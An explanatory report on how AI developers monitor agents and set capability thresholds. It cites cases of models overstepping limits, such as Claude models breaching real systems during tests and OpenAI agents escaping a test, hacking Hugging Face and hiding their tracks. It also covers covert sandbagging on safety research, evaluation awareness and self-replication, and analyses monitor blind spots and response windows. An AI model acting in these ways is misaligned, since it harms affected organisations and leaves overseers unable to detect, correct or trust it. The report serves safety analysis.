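### What monitoring has caught and missed

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and research, often on tasks lasting hours or days. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read much of this work afterward and flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 100,000 exchanges would produce 1,000 flags. Researchers read roughly 50 cases a week, so a second automated stage has to filter out most of the flags first.

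That second stage can fail to pass on real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers through this system, probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour. An agent practising a new skill could look even less alarming than one deleting other people's work.

Anthropic thought its monitoring would probably produce evidence of most kinds of serious misbehaviour, except sandbagging. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". However, it had not evaluated how well its staff investigate incidents. Its main monitoring system also did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Training had its own monitors, which might miss rare incidents. For most evaluations, Anthropic kept the records in case somebody needed them later.

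Between April and July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

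The transcripts existed all along, but nobody read them for three months. An attack attracts the least attention during a hacking test, because everyone expects the model to be attacking something. Still, three months is more than 2,000 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against AISI's hardest network took a little over five. A record that goes unread for three months would not stop an agent that learns at that speed.

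A company can also overlook a large gap in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, though this lapse concerned misuse by people rather than learning by agents.

OpenAI's record is no more reassuring. In July, its agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. In November, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research, a finding that the blogger thezvi discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. A monitor that misses a model doing less than it can may also miss the model acquiring a new skill, though the two aren't the same.

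These cases show that monitoring has serious gaps, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails, because nobody publishes a list of the incidents that monitors caught early and that came to nothing, and the incidents that everyone missed are unknown.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, checked some of this monitoring from inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed them in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

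In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, which might eventually help with skills that arise as by-products. Apollo Research will assess whether models could work against their developers undetected. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and assess several claims, including that models haven't tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.

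These assessors have less freedom than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objecting to the assessors' narrow assignments and lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

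The assessments also focus mostly on whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. But an agent could acquire a dangerous skill without misbehaving, for example by writing unusually good notes on a task its operators gave it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried an approach that suits this problem better. Several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information on how they use and monitor AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything, so it could catch changes between releases.

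### Noticing in time

Detection protects people only if they can notice, decide and act before the agent finishes. Suppose an agent will finish in 40 hours and a monitor raises the alarm after 10. The remaining 30 hours are enough if an engineer is on call, but not if nobody reads the warning until a weekly review three days later.

It also matters whether people can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic says that after-the-fact monitoring is a significant layer of defence against threats it can recover from. A company can recover from a skill file, a tool or a small trained model on its own machines, because staff can delete it when they find it, but not from weights on someone else's computer. Air and colleagues' chain of three copies took less than three hours, and each working copy adds another machine that defenders have to find.

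Slowing the agent down can therefore be as useful as watching it more closely. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, because its model weights take up terabytes. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. The slower rate gives a security team nearly two days to respond, and an unusual transfer is also easier to spot when it lasts that long.

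Automatic shut-offs can instead shorten the response time. Bensinger reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was still developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for its models. Such a system acts before a person confirms the alarm, so it will also stop some legitimate work.

All of this assumes that the agent runs on its developer's systems. If it runs on a rented computer, nobody may be reading its transcripts, and only a cloud provider checking its bills or the eventual victims could notice that something was wrong. Governments aren't well placed to connect reports from different victims either. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

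### Testing a list of skills

If observation is unreliable, tests before release matter more. Safety frameworks, which are developers' rules for tying safeguards to measured levels of capability, differ on what testers should look for.

OpenAI's framework is built mainly around a list of dangerous skills. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI lists a skill only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Three categories qualified in April 2025 and are still in use: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two.

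The argument for testing a list of skills is that each result points to a response. A high score in biology is a reason to filter biological requests, while a high score in hacking is a reason to strengthen containment. Lists also suit the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe in AI systems.

A list of capability thresholds tends to miss skills that aren't on it. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so Mythos Preview's hacking ability got no formal rating under the policy, whether or not Anthropic trained the model to hack. Yet rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that hacking was the biggest cause of the changes in the company's latest risk assessment.

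Evaluators can also miss a listed skill if the model recognises the test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research found its tests of GPT-6 Astra less informative because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated.

### General ability as a warning sign

The alternative is to treat rapid progress in general ability as a warning, even if nobody can name the skill that will follow. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does this for one of its four thresholds, automated research and development, although Anthropic currently tests only AI research for it. The other three thresholds cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds, and misaligned AI in positions where it could do irreversible damage.

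A model can cross this fourth threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Or AI progress could double in speed, if automation of research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81.

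Anthropic's reason, which resembles Bostrom's argument about intelligence amplification, is that automated AI research could make all the other listed threats, "and more", develop very quickly. The threshold therefore offers some protection against skills that nobody thought to list.

But general ability is an imprecise guide to any particular skill. Suppose general level and hacking skill have a correlation of 0.76, as in the earlier worked example, and both follow a bell curve. If regulators gave extra scrutiny to the most generally capable 10% of models, only about half of those models would be among the best 10% at hacking, and about half of the best hackers would escape scrutiny. Scrutinizing the top 30% would catch nearly nine in ten of the best hackers, but about seven in ten of the models scrutinized would be false alarms.

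If the threshold is low enough to be useful, this approach typically errs by raising false alarms. These may lead a developer to delay a harmless model or restrict useful work. Bensinger notes that OpenAI expects its extra security checks on Astra to sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work to defend computers.

General ability is also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. By August, according to rud.is, models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to separate them. Outside review may help. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared some private results from its monitoring for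 signs that research was speeding up.

### What happened to replication

Early frameworks gave autonomous replication a prominent place. It was an obvious danger to track, because switching off one machine doesn't stop an agent that is copying itself to others. It also seemed a good test of general autonomy, since an agent must combine many practical tasks to survive by itself.

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, a model's ability to replicate itself would have triggered a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" in 2024, which did not by itself require the stricter safeguards, and dropped replication from these thresholds in 2026. The checkpoint used ordinary software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, so Anthropic had in effect replaced a test of one dangerous skill with a measure of general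 ability. Its thresholds for AI research and for misaligned AI now cover part of the same risk. The April risk assessment of Mythos Preview still considered whether the model might copy itself out of the company and operate independently.

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked replication as part of a category called model autonomy. The 2025 revision moved it to a list of "research categories", along with sandbagging and long-range autonomy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The revised *Preparedness Framework* defines these as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Replication results therefore no longer determine whether OpenAI can release a model.

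thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected at the time that replication was developing too quickly to leave off the main list. He thought that a developer who defends only against dangers it can spell out in advance is bound to fail. The later replication results support him on the speed.

The change still makes some sense. If the ability to replicate comes mostly from software engineering skill, a separate test adds little warning beyond what a test of that skill already gives. But replication calls for different safeguards, such as protecting weights and monitoring outgoing traffic, and developers can plan these better if they know how close a model is to replicating. That is a good reason to keep measuring replication, even if the result doesn't decide whether a model is released.

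The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two approaches. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The code also lists model capabilities for them to consider, including self-replication, self-improvement, automated AI research and the ability to learn new tasks adaptively. The last comes closest to the question of whether an agent could acquire a missing skill, but the code doesn't set a level at which it becomes too dangerous. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the code, but kept its own framework as the foundation.

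### How far a model can improve between tests

A test result is out of date as soon as the model can do more than it could when tested. Frameworks allow for this with a safety margin between the capability level that triggers safeguards and the level that is dangerous. If C is the model's score when tested and G is the most it could rise before the next test, the model is safe without those safeguards until then only if C + G stays below the dangerous level.

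The growth G has several sources. A better harness or a set of tested skill files can raise a model's scores a lot without changing its weights. Further training, called fine-tuning, can also raise them. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticising OpenAI's revised framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

Anthropic's first safety policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning roughly that tests should give warning while a dangerous model would still need six times as much effective training compute. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed tests were worse at bringing out what a model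 could do.

A longer interval needs a larger margin. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. These figures describe successive new models, so they overstate how much one released model would gain from better notes and tools. They are a more reasonable guide for a company that keeps training and using its internal models.

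Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. The extra analysis works well for skills that emerge as by-products of training, because a new model prompts it. It is less suited to a model already in use that improves through skill files or a better harness, since no release marks the change. The next regular report might catch the change, but it could be months away.

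Testers could measure part of G directly. Suppose two agents succeed in 20% of attempts at a hacking test. The testers then give each agent a week on isolated machines, with the same budget for computing power and permission to take notes, build tools and train small models. If one then scores 22% and the other 60%, the second needs a much larger margin.

Such a test would cost far more than an ordinary one, and it couldn't cover a tool that somebody invents the following month. It would also create some of the dangerous skills it measures, in the form of notes, tools and small models. The testers could delete these afterwards, but until then they would have to keep all of them from leaving the isolated machines.
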